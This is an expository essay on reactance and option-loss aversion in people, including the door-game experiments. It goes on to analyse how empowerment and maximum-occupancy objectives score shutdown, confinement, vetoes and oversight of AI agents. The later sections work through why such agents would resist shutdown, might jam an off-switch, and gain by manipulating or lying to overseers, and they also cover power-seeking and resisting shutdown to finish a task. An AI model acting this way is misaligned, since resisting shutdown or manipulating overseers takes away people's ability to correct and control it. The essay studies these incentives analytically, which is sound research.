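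People may have been less angry because they saw no point in objecting or because they no longer minded. Granulo and colleagues' evidence points to a change in what people think about. People who read about a planned ban on commuting by car thought more about what they would personally lose than people who read about an existing ban, and asking people to write about personal losses increased their resistance. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, had already found that people reacted against a policy only when the experimenters directed their undivided attention to how restrictive it was, and otherwise endorsed it. But a planned policy is also easier to stop than an existing one, so the different responses to the two car bans could come from timing, certainty or both.

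### Restrictions that people went on resenting

Some people resent a restriction even after it is in force. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, studied housewives after a local ordinance banned detergents containing phosphates. They thought better of the banned detergents than a control group did, as reactance theory predicts. Those who had to give up their usual brand also rated phosphate-free detergents as less effective than did those who could keep theirs. Laurin and colleagues might reply that the ban was not absolute, because a determined shopper could drive out of the area. But if any such loophole makes a ban uncertain, very few laws are certain, and their finding applies to little outside the laboratory.

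A more direct test also failed to find the pattern. Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019), in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, told 109 students in Salzburg about a scheme of mostly environmental chores at their university. The chores were voluntary, compulsory for a six-month trial, or compulsory with no end date. Neither compulsory version produced significantly more reactance than the voluntary one, and the paper's regression results and group averages conflict on which compulsory version produced more. Among students who cared little about the environment, both compulsory versions made the chores less attractive, so the students with the most to resent did not rationalize the rule even when it had no end date. The experiment was small, and it varied how long the rule would last rather than whether it would take effect.

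Pandemic research shows that vaccine mandates can provoke reactance, but most of it compares compulsory with voluntary vaccination, so it provides little evidence about the effect of certainty. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, a study in Germany and the United States, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found that reactance to a COVID-19 mandate could lower people's intention to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. If this holds outside surveys, people may comply with a mandate they cannot escape but resist other measures they can still refuse.

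A vaccine mandate takes away everyone's option to refuse, but not everyone reacts against it. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Soveri and colleagues in which a message calling vaccination mandatory increased reactance only in people already prone to it. In an experiment reported in *Reactance revisited*, the more people had intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine, the less reactance they felt to a mandate and the more they felt when the vaccine was scarce.

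### When a second threat makes things worse

Siegel and Rosenberg (2024), in *The reactive spiral*, tested whether a person still angry about one threat is more sensitive to the next. If people got used to restrictions, they should instead resist each new one less. The study gave 130 participants a writing task that either aroused reactance or was harmless, and then a message threatening a large or a small restriction of choice. When the restriction was large, people who had done the provoking task felt more threatened and angrier, and viewed the policy more negatively.

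They were not significantly more likely to say they would complain to the university president. A further analysis linked the writing task to these intentions indirectly, through anger, perceived threat and attitudes, but that is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups. Sharon and Jack Brehm had expected one threat to add to another only if the two were related, but in this experiment unrelated threats did so too.

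An earlier threat can also reduce resistance to a later one. In 2020, Schumpe and colleagues described a "reactance decoy", in which people first read an irritating message, vented their reactance on it, and then resisted the main message less. The effect of the first threat may depend on what people do before the second. In the decoy procedure they can vent, while in Wortman and Brehm's account they try to regain control and fail. Siegel and Rosenberg's idea applies only while the first reactance lasts, so a guard who locks a second door while Anna is still furious about the first should expect more resistance than one who waits a week.

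## Paying to keep options from disappearing

Most of the evidence on bans comes from what people say about them, and people give up nothing by telling a researcher that a ban is annoying. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) measured how much money people would give up to stop an option from disappearing. In their computer game, no other person takes the option away, so anger at such a person cannot explain why players try to keep it.

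### The door game

The screen shows three doors. Clicking on a door takes the player into the room behind it but earns nothing. Each click inside the room pays a small, random sum. The player has 100 clicks, so every move to another room uses up one that could have earned money.

In the ordinary version, all three doors stay available. In the vanishing version, every click shrinks the two doors the player is not using by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restores it to full size. If the player neglects a door for 15 clicks in a row, it disappears for the rest of the game.

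In the first experiment, 157 people each played one of the two versions. They knew the rules but not what the rooms paid. Every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, so the best plan was to enter any room and stay there, which would earn about $3.

Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.70 times on average, compared with 7.47 times for the others. Switching cost them 14% of what they could have earned, compared with 8%. A player could keep all three doors open for the whole game with about 14 switches by spending seven clicks on each room in turn, so the players whose doors could vanish switched more than they needed to, even to save every door.

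Players whose doors could vanish switched most between the 11th and 20th clicks, when doors first came close to vanishing, whereas the other players switched most in the first ten. Both groups then slowed down. In the last ten clicks, when saving a door was of almost no further use, the players whose doors could vanish still switched more than the others (1.27 times against 0.75).

These players were still learning what the rooms paid, so they had a good reason to keep rooms that might turn out to be better. Shin and Ariely accept that the lost earnings in this experiment are not evidence of irrational behaviour.

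### Ignorance and hidden costs

In the second experiment, some players received information that should have weakened this reason. Of the 105 players, some practised for 50 unpaid clicks before playing for money. Others saw a graph of the three payoff patterns and learned that all the rooms paid the same on average. The rest started with no information, as before.

Informed players switched somewhat less overall, but the threat of vanishing doors still made them switch more. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between informed and uninformed players. Players with vanishing doors gave up on their least favourite room after about 27 clicks on average, compared with about 10 for the other players. Practice widened this gap.

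Threatened players were also more likely to enter another room, click once and go straight back, which uses three clicks to sample one payment. This was rare in both groups (0.36 times per player against 0.07), so it accounts for only a little of the extra switching. The graph did not show which payment pattern belonged to which room, so a player who preferred steady payments to erratic ones still had a reason to explore. This reason should have been weaker for players who had already practised in the same rooms.

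Players can also easily overlook a lost click, because they never see money leave their total. In the third experiment, 86 people practised for 100 clicks and then played for money. Some paid an extra 3 cents for every switch and saw each deduction on the screen. Players with vanishing doors still switched more than players without them (an average of 13.26 times against 5.36). Switching averaged 6.65 times with the fee and 10.8 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The fee did not reliably change the effect of the threat of losing doors.

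Shin and Ariely write that the fee doubled the cost of switching, but their payoff table gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment, which would make the increase only 30%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people keep switching when they can see the cost than that they do so when it is much higher.

### Wanting a choice or hating a loss

Suppose again that Anna pays five euros to keep her door from locking, when being able to go out is worth only two euros to her. She might enjoy having the choice, or she might hate to see it disappear. Either motive would produce option-loss aversion. We can tell the two motives apart if the door locks but Anna can unlock it at any time by pressing a free button. She then has no reason to pay if she only enjoys having the choice, but she may still pay if she hates to see the door lock.

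Shin and Ariely call these two motives the desire for flexibility and aversion to loss. (They distinguish the second from loss aversion in the usual sense, because a person can dislike a loss without weighing it against a gain of the same size.) Their fourth experiment separated the two with a button much like Anna's. They divided 91 people into five groups. In three groups, whenever a door vanished, a small box appeared in its place. Clicking the box brought the door back and put the player in the room, just as clicking the door would have done. Depending on the group, this cost nothing, 6 cents or 30 cents.

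The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, in case earlier players had kept every door open only because they had no reason to prefer one.

When restoring a door is free, its disappearance doesn't change what the player can do next or how much doing it costs. A player who wanted only flexibility should therefore play as if the doors never disappeared, and so should an agent that maximizes empowerment.

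| Version of the game | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.06 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.76 |
| Vanished doors come back free | 10.38 |
| Vanished doors come back for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| Vanished doors come back for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could restore a door for free still switched much more than players whose doors never vanished (p = 0.016). A desire for flexibility does not explain this. Such a desire also predicts that people should work harder to save a door when getting it back costs 30 cents, about ten clicks' earnings, than when getting it back is free, but the three groups with a restoration box did not differ reliably.

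Shin and Ariely also conclude that aversion to loss matters more than flexibility. The evidence for this is weaker, because it relies on the *absence* of a significant difference between free restoration and permanent loss (10.38 against 12.76 switches, p = 0.475). With only about 18 people per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Based on a calculation from the published test, free restoration could plausibly have reduced the number of switches by up to 9 or increased it by up to 4. The total effect of vanishing doors in this experiment was 6.70 switches, so flexibility could account for most of it or none.

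Players may also have distrusted the box, or not thought about it until a door had disappeared. Those who kept every door open never learned how easily one could be restored. Shin and Ariely report that changing how conspicuous the disappearance was had no observable effect on play, which counts against the simpler explanation that shrinking doors catch the eye. They describe the fourth experiment as initial evidence, which seems right.

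Other research suggests that people do like having a choice when no option is about to disappear. In 2003, Bown and colleagues gave people choices between nightclubs, bank accounts and casino spinners. Savage (2024) explains in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* that people tended to favour an option when it came paired with another, even if the other was objectively inferior. Nobody had directly replicated this work when Savage described a plan to do so with about 1,000 people.

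*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) reports that people also prefer decisions they can reverse, although reversibility may not make them happier. Photography students who could change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who could not. So although the door game is fairly good evidence that people dislike losing options, it does not rule out a separate taste for flexibility.

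### Good reasons to keep a door open

Keeping an unused option is often sensible, and a person who does so need not have any special feeling about losing it. Suppose Anna will decide tomorrow whether to visit the garden or the library. She doesn't know which she will feel like, and the two moods are equally likely. The place that suits her mood will be worth four euros to her, and the other one euro. If only the garden is open, she can expect

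0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 euros.

If both are open, she will get four euros' worth whatever her mood. The library door is therefore worth 1.5 euros to her today, even though she may never go through it. In general,

value of a set of options = the sum, over possible moods, of (the chance of that mood × the value of the best option in the set for someone in that mood).

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. He proved that someone with a consistent preference for larger sets chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes. If Anna pays up to 1.5 euros to keep the library open, she is not showing option-loss aversion.

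She may also expect to learn something about the world. Economists use the term quasi-option value for what a person gains by delaying an irreversible step until more information arrives. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Henry, and the OECD discusses it in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. A player in the door game who doesn't yet know which room pays best has this reason to keep all three available.

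If such reasons explain the switching, people should let doors disappear once they can tell that some are worse than others. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, tested this with nine doors and 300 clicks. For half the players, every door gave an average of 3 points a click. For the other half, three doors gave an average of 1 point, three gave 3 and three gave 5. As before, doors either stayed available or disappeared after 15 clicks elsewhere.

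Keeping nine such doors open takes about six clicks in every ten, which leaves few for earning. Ejova and colleagues therefore expected people to give up some doors more readily than with three. This did not happen when all the doors paid the same, and players with vanishing doors still switched about four times in the last ten clicks. When the doors differed in value, people found the good ones and gave up most of the bad ones. They ended up using one to three doors, compared with four to six when the doors were equal.

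This suggests that people overpay to keep options mainly when they can't easily tell them apart. However, the experiment had only eight people in each of its four groups, and their strategies varied widely. *Investigations of sales representatives' valuation of options* (Bonney, Plouffe and Brady, 2016) describes three studies modelled on the door game, in which salespeople valued disappearing options more than other people did, especially if they were rule-bound thinkers or worked for performance-based pay.

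Whether another option is worth keeping also depends on how the current one will change. Playing a musical instrument becomes more rewarding with practice, so it makes sense to stick with one, but a berry patch runs out, so a forager needs somewhere else to go. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) had 63 students play in three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms. They told the students that one casino's slot machines paid more the longer someone stayed, that another's paid less, and that the third's stayed the same. The length of stay didn't actually affect the payouts in any of them.

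In the stable casino, students switched rooms 5.5 times on average when all rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when neglected rooms closed. The threat of closure increased switching most in the casino where spare rooms would be most useful because students expected payoffs to fall. This counts against an aversion to loss that operates the same way everywhere. But the threat also increased switching in the casino where payoffs supposedly rose and students had the least reason to keep alternatives.

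Neth and colleagues suggest that even this may be sensible, because outside a laboratory people can rarely be sure that their favourite option will never get worse. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because if habits from ordinary life can justify keeping useless options in a game, almost any amount of switching could count as rational.

### When the rewards drift

In *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018) ran another test with a game whose payoffs really do change, comparing people's choices with those of a learning model. A bandit task, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. It is "restless" if the rewards drift over time, so that a poor option may later become the best one.

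The model keeps an estimate of what each option pays, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. After each choice it updates the estimate by a rule called a Kalman filter:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (reward received − old estimate).

The number *k* lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the estimate is more uncertain. If the old estimate is 50 points, the reward is 60 and *k* is 0.3, the new estimate is 53. The estimate for an option that nobody has tried for a while becomes more uncertain, since the reward may have drifted.

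The model chooses by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one plausible value at random for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. It usually selects options that have given high rewards, but it sometimes returns to a neglected one because the range of plausible values for that option has widened. These returns gather information and would occur even if no option could vanish.

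The model matched people's choices very well in the ordinary restless task, but their choices departed from it systematically when neglected options could vanish. Since the model doesn't account for disappearance, the departure gives some idea of what the threat adds to ordinary curiosity about the other options.

Navarro and colleagues call the departure a loss aversion signal, but they leave open what produces it. Hedging is an obvious alternative explanation. When rewards drift, a poor option may improve, so a player who looks ahead would accept lower rewards now to keep a few spare options, even without minding their loss. The model leaves out this future value, so both a far-sighted player and a loss-averse one would depart from it. Telling them apart would require a model that calculates what each spare option is worth over the rest of the game, because only switching beyond what that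 value justifies would be option-loss aversion.

Loss aversion, in the usual sense of giving losses extra weight, may also not explain extra searching. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* reports that people alternated between options more when they faced losses than when they faced gains. Models that gave losses extra weight did not reproduce this difference, which suggests that another process caused it. Players who rush back to a shrinking door may likewise just be searching more carefully under threat.

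### Nobody else closes the doors

In all these games, doors disappear by a rule the experimenter fixed beforehand, and nobody decides during play that a particular person should lose a particular door. In Anna's case, the closest equivalent is the door that jams in a storm. Players might still feel some reactance at a shrinking door, but we can't tell this from how often they switch rooms, because a player who clicks on a shrinking door may be angry, anxious or just thorough.

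Players can also save any door with one click, as long as they act in time. The game therefore measures what people will give up to avoid a loss they can still prevent. It is a poor guide to how they behave after an overseer has locked them in and they can't undo it.

A modified game could test whether people try harder to keep options when another person has the power to remove them. One group would play against somebody who chooses which doors start to shrink, and a second group would play with a computer that shrinks the same doors at the same moments. Both groups would face the same losses and could prevent them at the same price. If people paid more to keep doors open when another person was choosing, a dislike of losing options could not explain the difference.

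## How empowerment scores shutdown, confinement and oversight

Researchers have to infer how much people mind losing an option, for instance from how many clicks they use to keep it available. For a machine that maximizes empowerment, a formula determines how much losing an option matters. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summed up the idea in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

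### From actions to later sensor readings

The formula comes from communication theory. A channel connects what a sender transmits to what a receiver gets, and noise may garble the message on the way. The channel's capacity is the greatest amount of information that can get through. In empowerment the agent is at both ends of the channel. It transmits by acting, and it receives through its own sensors some steps later. For an agent in a given state,

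empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) × *p*(*s*|*a*) × log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)],

where the sum runs over every *a* and every *s*, and

- *a* is a sequence of *n* actions, *n* being the horizon (the number of future steps the calculation covers),
- *s* is what the agent's sensors read after the last action,
- *p*(*s*|*a*) is the chance of that reading if the agent carries out that sequence,
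- *p*(*a*) is how often the agent would choose each sequence in an imaginary trial, and
- *p*(*s*) is how often each reading would then turn up overall.

The world determines *p*(*s*|*a*), and the formula uses the *p*(*a*) that makes the sum largest. If every sequence leads to the same readings with the same probabilities, the ratio in the brackets is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the agent has no empowerment.

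Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the *p*(*a*) in the formula does not describe how the agent actually behaves. A typical empowerment-driven agent calculates the score of the state each available action would lead to, then takes the action that leads to the highest-scoring one.

An equivalent way to write the formula is

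empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)].

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the reading for someone who doesn't know which sequence the agent chose, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty for someone who does. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the two parts as the variety of outcomes and the agent's control over them. In a world without chance, each sequence leads to exactly one reading, so *H*(*S*|*A*) is zero. *H*(*S*) is largest when all *N* readings the agent can bring about are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ *N*. Empowerment in such a world is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in *n* steps.

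### A robot on a tiled floor

Suppose a robot stands on an endless tiled floor. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring tiles or stay put, and its sensors report which tile it is on. With a horizon of three steps it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same tile. It can reach its own tile, 4 tiles that are one move away, 8 that are two moves away and 12 that are three moves away, which makes 25. (For any horizon, Klyubin and colleagues give the number as 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1.)

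If an overseer freezes the robot for one step and then releases it, the robot has two useful steps left and can reach 13 tiles. If the overseer instead seals it in a room of four tiles, it can reach only those four. If the overseer switches it off for good, and its sensors give the same blank reading whatever actions it had planned, only one outcome is left.

| Situation | Distinguishable states within three steps | Empowerment in bits |
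|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 25 | 4.64 |
| One-step pause | 13 | 3.70 |
| Sealed four-tile room | 4 | 2.00 |
| Permanent shutdown | 1 | 0 |

The score cannot fall below zero, so nothing can be worse for this robot than permanent shutdown. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest using a falling score as an early warning that an agent is close to the limits of what it can survive.

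### An overseer with a veto

Shutdown and confinement remove states outright. An overseer who sometimes overrules the robot makes the result of its actions uncertain, so we need the full empowerment formula.

Say the robot can leave a valve shut, which is the default, or open it. If it tries to open the valve, the overseer keeps the valve shut with probability *q*. The overseer never interferes with the default. Afterwards the robot senses only whether the valve is open. If it tries to open the valve in a fraction *x* of the imaginary trials, then

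*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*) = *h*(*x*(1 − *q*)) − *x* × *h*(*q*),

where *h*(*y*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *y*. The first term is the uncertainty about the valve, and the second is the part of it that comes from the overseer. Choosing the best *x* gives

empowerment = log₂(1 + (1 − *q*) × *q*^(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

| Chance of a veto | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
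| 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 |

A 10% chance of a veto reduces the robot's empowerment by almost a quarter, and a 50% chance reduces it by about two thirds. These losses are larger than the chance of a veto because a shut valve no longer shows whether the robot left it alone or tried to open it and failed.

A warning light that the robot can see, and that comes on whenever the overseer steps in, would remove this ambiguity. A shut valve with no light would mean that the robot chose the default. An open valve, or a shut valve with the light on, would mean that it chose to open the valve. The robot's two choices would always lead to outcomes it can tell apart, so its empowerment would be 1 bit for every value of *q*, even if the veto is certain. In that case the overseer controls the valve completely, but the robot still controls whether the light comes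 on, and the formula counts that as a full choice.

This follows from how Klyubin and colleagues define control. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, also from 2005, they consider an animal that lives in darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. They also allow the final reading to include the agent's memory, so a robot that remembers trying to open the valve can tell its choices apart without any light. Working out how much a veto reduces the empowerment of an empowerment maximizer therefore requires first specifying what the agent senses.

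The usual calculation may also overstate how much empowerment a veto removes, because in it the agent fixes each sequence of actions in advance and can't react to what happens along the way. A robot that could react would be able to wait until the overseer left and then open the valve, but a fixed sequence would only open it at the right moment by luck.

### An overseer who only watches

If an overseer watches the robot and never interferes, every *p*(*s*|*a*) stays the same, and so does the robot's empowerment. Likewise, an empowerment maximizer in Anna's place would lose no empowerment because of the guard who has a key to her room but would not use it whatever she did.

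A veto lowers empowerment even if the overseer never has to use it, because empowerment counts options the agent never uses. A robot that always leaves the valve shut scores 0.76 bits instead of 1 if the overseer would veto one in ten attempts to open it.

An overseer can also raise the score. Klyubin and colleagues calculated an agent's empowerment over five steps on the tiled floor, with and without a box. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 tiles, which gives a score of 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can't move blocks some of its paths, and close to the box the score falls as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, each outcome combines the agent's position with the box's, and the score can rise to 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the score returns to 5.93 bits.

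An overseer who reacts to the robot can raise its empowerment score, rather like the box it can push. Suppose the robot can reliably make the overseer either stay or walk away, can see which happens, and can do this without affecting its own choice about the valve. This adds one bit, about four times what the robot loses to a one-in-ten veto, so it scores higher with this overseer in the room than it would alone.

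The robot gains the same extra bit of empowerment whether it gets the overseer to leave by asking politely, setting off a false alarm or lying about the valve. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world", which includes the overseer. A corrigible agent must not manipulate its overseers, but empowerment rewards any dependable influence over them. The incentive is weaker if the overseer's reactions are hard to predict or if the robot can't see them.

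### Is shutdown always a drastic loss?

Permanent shutdown brings an agent's empowerment score to zero when every off state looks the same. But how much the agent loses, and whether it treats shutdown differently from a pause, depends on how the designer sets up the calculation, so it doesn't follow that an empowerment maximizer would do almost anything to stay on.

The horizon is one of them. For the robot on the open floor,

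| Horizon | Left alone | Off for three steps, then restarted | Off for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 4.64 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 7.79 bits | 6.82 bits | 0 |
| 100 steps | 14.30 bits | 14.21 bits | 0 |

With a horizon of three steps, a three-step pause scores the same as permanent shutdown, because the calculation ends before the robot can act again. With a horizon of 100 steps, the same pause reduces empowerment by less than a tenth of a bit. A longer horizon therefore makes a robot more tolerant of short interruptions, but it also increases the empowerment the robot would lose from permanent shutdown.

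These figures assume that the restart is certain. Suppose instead that the robot wakes up after three steps with probability *r*, which its actions can't affect, and otherwise stays off. Its ten-step score is then *r* × 6.82 bits, provided that "still off" counts as a distinct reading. A nine-in-ten chance of restart gives 6.14 bits, and an even chance gives 3.41. An agent that expects its overseers to restart it therefore has much less reason to avoid the switch than one that doesn't, even if the switch is pressed equally often for both.

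The logarithm also limits the loss. Halving the number of reachable states always reduces empowerment by one bit, whether the agent goes from a million states to half a million or from two to one. Sealing the robot in the four-tile room takes away 21 of its 25 tiles and reduces its empowerment by 2.64 bits. If it is then switched off, it loses only 2 more bits. An agent that could reach a million distinguishable states would lose about 20 bits by being switched off, only about four times what the robot would lose if it were switched off while it could reach all 25 tiles.

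The robot should accept a risk of permanent shutdown if the possible gain is large enough. If it maximizes the expected empowerment of the next state, as Salge and colleagues' agents do, it will give up its 25 tiles for a 50% chance of more than 625 states and a 50% chance of permanent shutdown, because half of log₂ 625 is log₂ 25. A machine that put survival above everything else would refuse that bet no matter how many states it offered.

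The score for shutdown also depends on what the robot's sensors read once it is off. Suppose the robot will shut down for good after two steps, and its horizon is three. If every off state gives the same blank reading, it scores 0. If the reading still includes the tile on which it stopped, it can choose among 13 final readings and scores 3.70 bits, the same as for a one-step pause. Adding an off-switch that the robot can press itself raises its score from 4.64 to 4.70 bits, because "off" becomes a 26th outcome, although pressing the switch would then lower the score.

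### Losses and gains weigh the same

Because the formula has no reference point, going from 25 tiles to 13 lowers the robot's score by 0.94 bits, and going back raises it by the same amount. Freezing and releasing the robot a hundred times leaves its score unchanged. A person with option-loss aversion would give up more to prevent the loss than to gain the same options back.

A robot that can reach 13 tiles might still look loss-averse, because gaining 12 tiles would raise its score by 0.94 bits while losing 12 would lower it by 3.70. This asymmetry comes from the logarithm, which makes each additional tile worth less than the last, and not from what the robot used to have. To tell such a robot apart from a loss-averse agent, an experimenter would need to vary the agent's history while keeping its present options fixed.

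### What simulated agents did in danger

Salge and colleagues put an empowerment-driven agent in a small world of blocks, somewhat like *Minecraft*. The agent could move, pick up a block, put one down, destroy the one it was carrying or do nothing. Before each turn, for each possible action, it simulated 1,000 random 15-step sequences from the resulting state and counted the different places where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

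In one experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and an agent next to lava died and could no longer move. The agent usually picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It never touched the lava. The agent had no penalty for dying and no goal of reaching the other side, but dying would have left it unable to go anywhere, and the bridge let it reach more places.

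In another experiment, the lava spread. At first the agent behaved much as before, because the lava cut off very few of the roughly 55 to 65 places it could reach. It started to respond only when that count began to drop, around the tenth turn. Its response varied between runs because the counting was partly random. In one run the agent built an island, in another it dug tunnels, and in a third it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

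This is fairly good evidence that an empowerment maximizer will rebuild its surroundings to keep itself going. It would value jamming an off-switch as much as building a dam, if the switch threatened as many of the places it could reach. But the lava was shrinking the agent's living space as well as threatening to kill it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent was responding to the threat of death or to confinement. The agent's slow start also suggests that it might ignore an overseer's preparations for shutdown until they reduced the number of places it could reach.

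The empowerment score counts places the agent could go to but never leave. In the same world, an agent that couldn't climb stood on the surface and hardly moved. Its score included the pits it could have dug, even though it would have been stuck at the bottom. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return. On that measure, a permanent off-switch within a robot's reach would add nothing to its score.

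Other simulations gave the agent a limited supply of energy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, put an empowerment agent with a five-step horizon in a four-room building with food in each room. It stood in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, went to the food when its energy ran low, and repeated this endlessly. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, used a grid of 25 cells with food in two opposite corners, where an agent that ran out of energy could no longer move. Their empowerment agent, also with a five-step horizon, settled near one source and explored only a little. The other source was eight moves away, beyond its horizon. They did not try a ten-step horizon because of the computing it would need. With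 five actions, there are 3,125 possible five-step sequences but almost ten million ten-step sequences.

In all of these worlds, empowerment kept the agent away from death and in a small, well-connected area. The worlds show how such agents respond to hazards and hunger, but none contained an overseer. We can only infer from the formula how the agents would respond to a person who could switch them off.

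### Objectives that add up the whole future

Empowerment scores each state by a single reading *n* steps ahead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose an objective that adds up variety over the agent's whole future, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state is the expected sum, over all later steps *t*, of

*γ*^*t* × (*α* × variety of the agent's own actions + *β* × unpredictability of the next state).

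*γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and *α* and *β* weight the two kinds of variety. An agent that is off has one action and one next state forever, so the value of being off is zero.

With *α* = 1, *β* = 0 and *γ* = 0.98, the robot on the open floor does best by choosing among its five actions at random. This yields 2.32 bits at each step and 2.32 / (1 − 0.98) = 116 bits in total. The robot loses about 7 of those bits in a three-step pause and all 116 in a permanent shutdown, whereas its three-step empowerment score was the same for both. This objective therefore describes an agent that is meant to tolerate being paused but would resist being destroyed better than that score does.

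Agents that follow the maximum-occupancy principle are also livelier. In one simulation, a mouse had to leave its home for food while a cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded for being alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, a maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. It also took fewer risks as its energy fell, and headed straight for food when it was close to starving.

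The two objectives also score oversight differently. When *β* is zero, occupancy depends on which actions the agent can choose, not on what they accomplish. An overseer could overrule every action without lowering the agent's occupancy, as long as this didn't bring the agent closer to death. When *β* is positive, an overseer who overrules the agent at random may even raise its occupancy, because the next state becomes less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that such agents could be drawn to a room where they moved at random whatever they did, although more far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. Such noise would lower an agent's empowerment.

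The aversion to shutdown disappears if the formula subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from the variety of the agent's actions at each step. Choosing at random among five actions then earns log₂ 5 − log₂ 5 = 0, and being off, which leaves one action, earns log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that such an agent is indifferent between living and dying, and in their simulation it died very quickly.

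Kiefer argues that maximum-occupancy agents seem goal-directed only because a survival instinct is already implicit in how the modeller divides the world into states and actions. The example above supports this, since such an agent avoids being switched off because the modeller gave the off state a single action and then rewarded having more than one. Active inference, a rival approach in which an agent acts to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty, makes the survival instinct explicit. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave their active-inference agent a low preference for running out of energy, and it survived for a long time by staying close to one food source, much as the empowerment agent did.

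Catenacci Volpi and Polani combine empowerment with ordinary tasks by counting only those ways of acting that keep the agent's expected reward, on average, above a chosen level. Raising that level may leave the agent with fewer options, so commitment to a goal can reduce its empowerment. An agent with a demanding task would then have less empowerment to protect, though needing to finish the task might give it a new reason to stay on.

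### Power without a further purpose

The usual argument for expecting machines to seek power is that power helps them achieve other goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out one version, in which agents avoid shutdown because it limits their ability to achieve future goals. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that power-seeking can also come directly from a drive to keep options open, even when it doesn't immediately increase reward.

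Part of this is true almost by definition. If two regions give the same short-term reward but one allows many more actions than the other, an agent that maximizes only that reward may be indifferent between them. An agent with an empowerment term in its objective will choose the region where it has more control.

Hayashi and Takahashi make a stronger claim, which concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a universal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which no real computer could do. Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that penalizes the gap between the agent's current policy and the best one, and they show that

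approximate empowerment = true empowerment − this gap.

As the agent learns, the gap closes and approximate empowerment rises to meet true empowerment. They conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment.

The equation doesn't establish that every sufficiently intelligent agent will want control for its own sake. Closing the gap makes the agent's estimate of empowerment accurate in whatever state it is in, but gives it no reason to move to a state where true empowerment is higher. The agent also ends up with AIXI's policy, which maximizes reward, so any power it seeks in the long run could still be a means to reward. The paper contains no experiments that might separate the two motives. It does make a good case that designers who add an empowerment bonus to encourage exploration may get an agent that wants control for its own sake.

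An agent might also come to value staying on without any term for empowerment in its objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the agent confuses what is useful with what is rewarding, it gets a little reward for each step toward shutdown, because those steps are useful. It may then put off the shutdown indefinitely to keep getting that reward. Such an agent would resist being switched off, as an empowerment maximizer might, but it need not resist being sealed in a four-tile room if it could keep taking those steps there.

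## Resisting shutdown in order to finish a task

Suppose a robot has 100 parcels to sort and earns a point for each one. It places no value on having options. If someone switches it off for good after 40 parcels, it loses the 60 points it would still have earned, so it would give up anything less than 60 points to stay on. After the hundredth parcel, it has no reason to resist.

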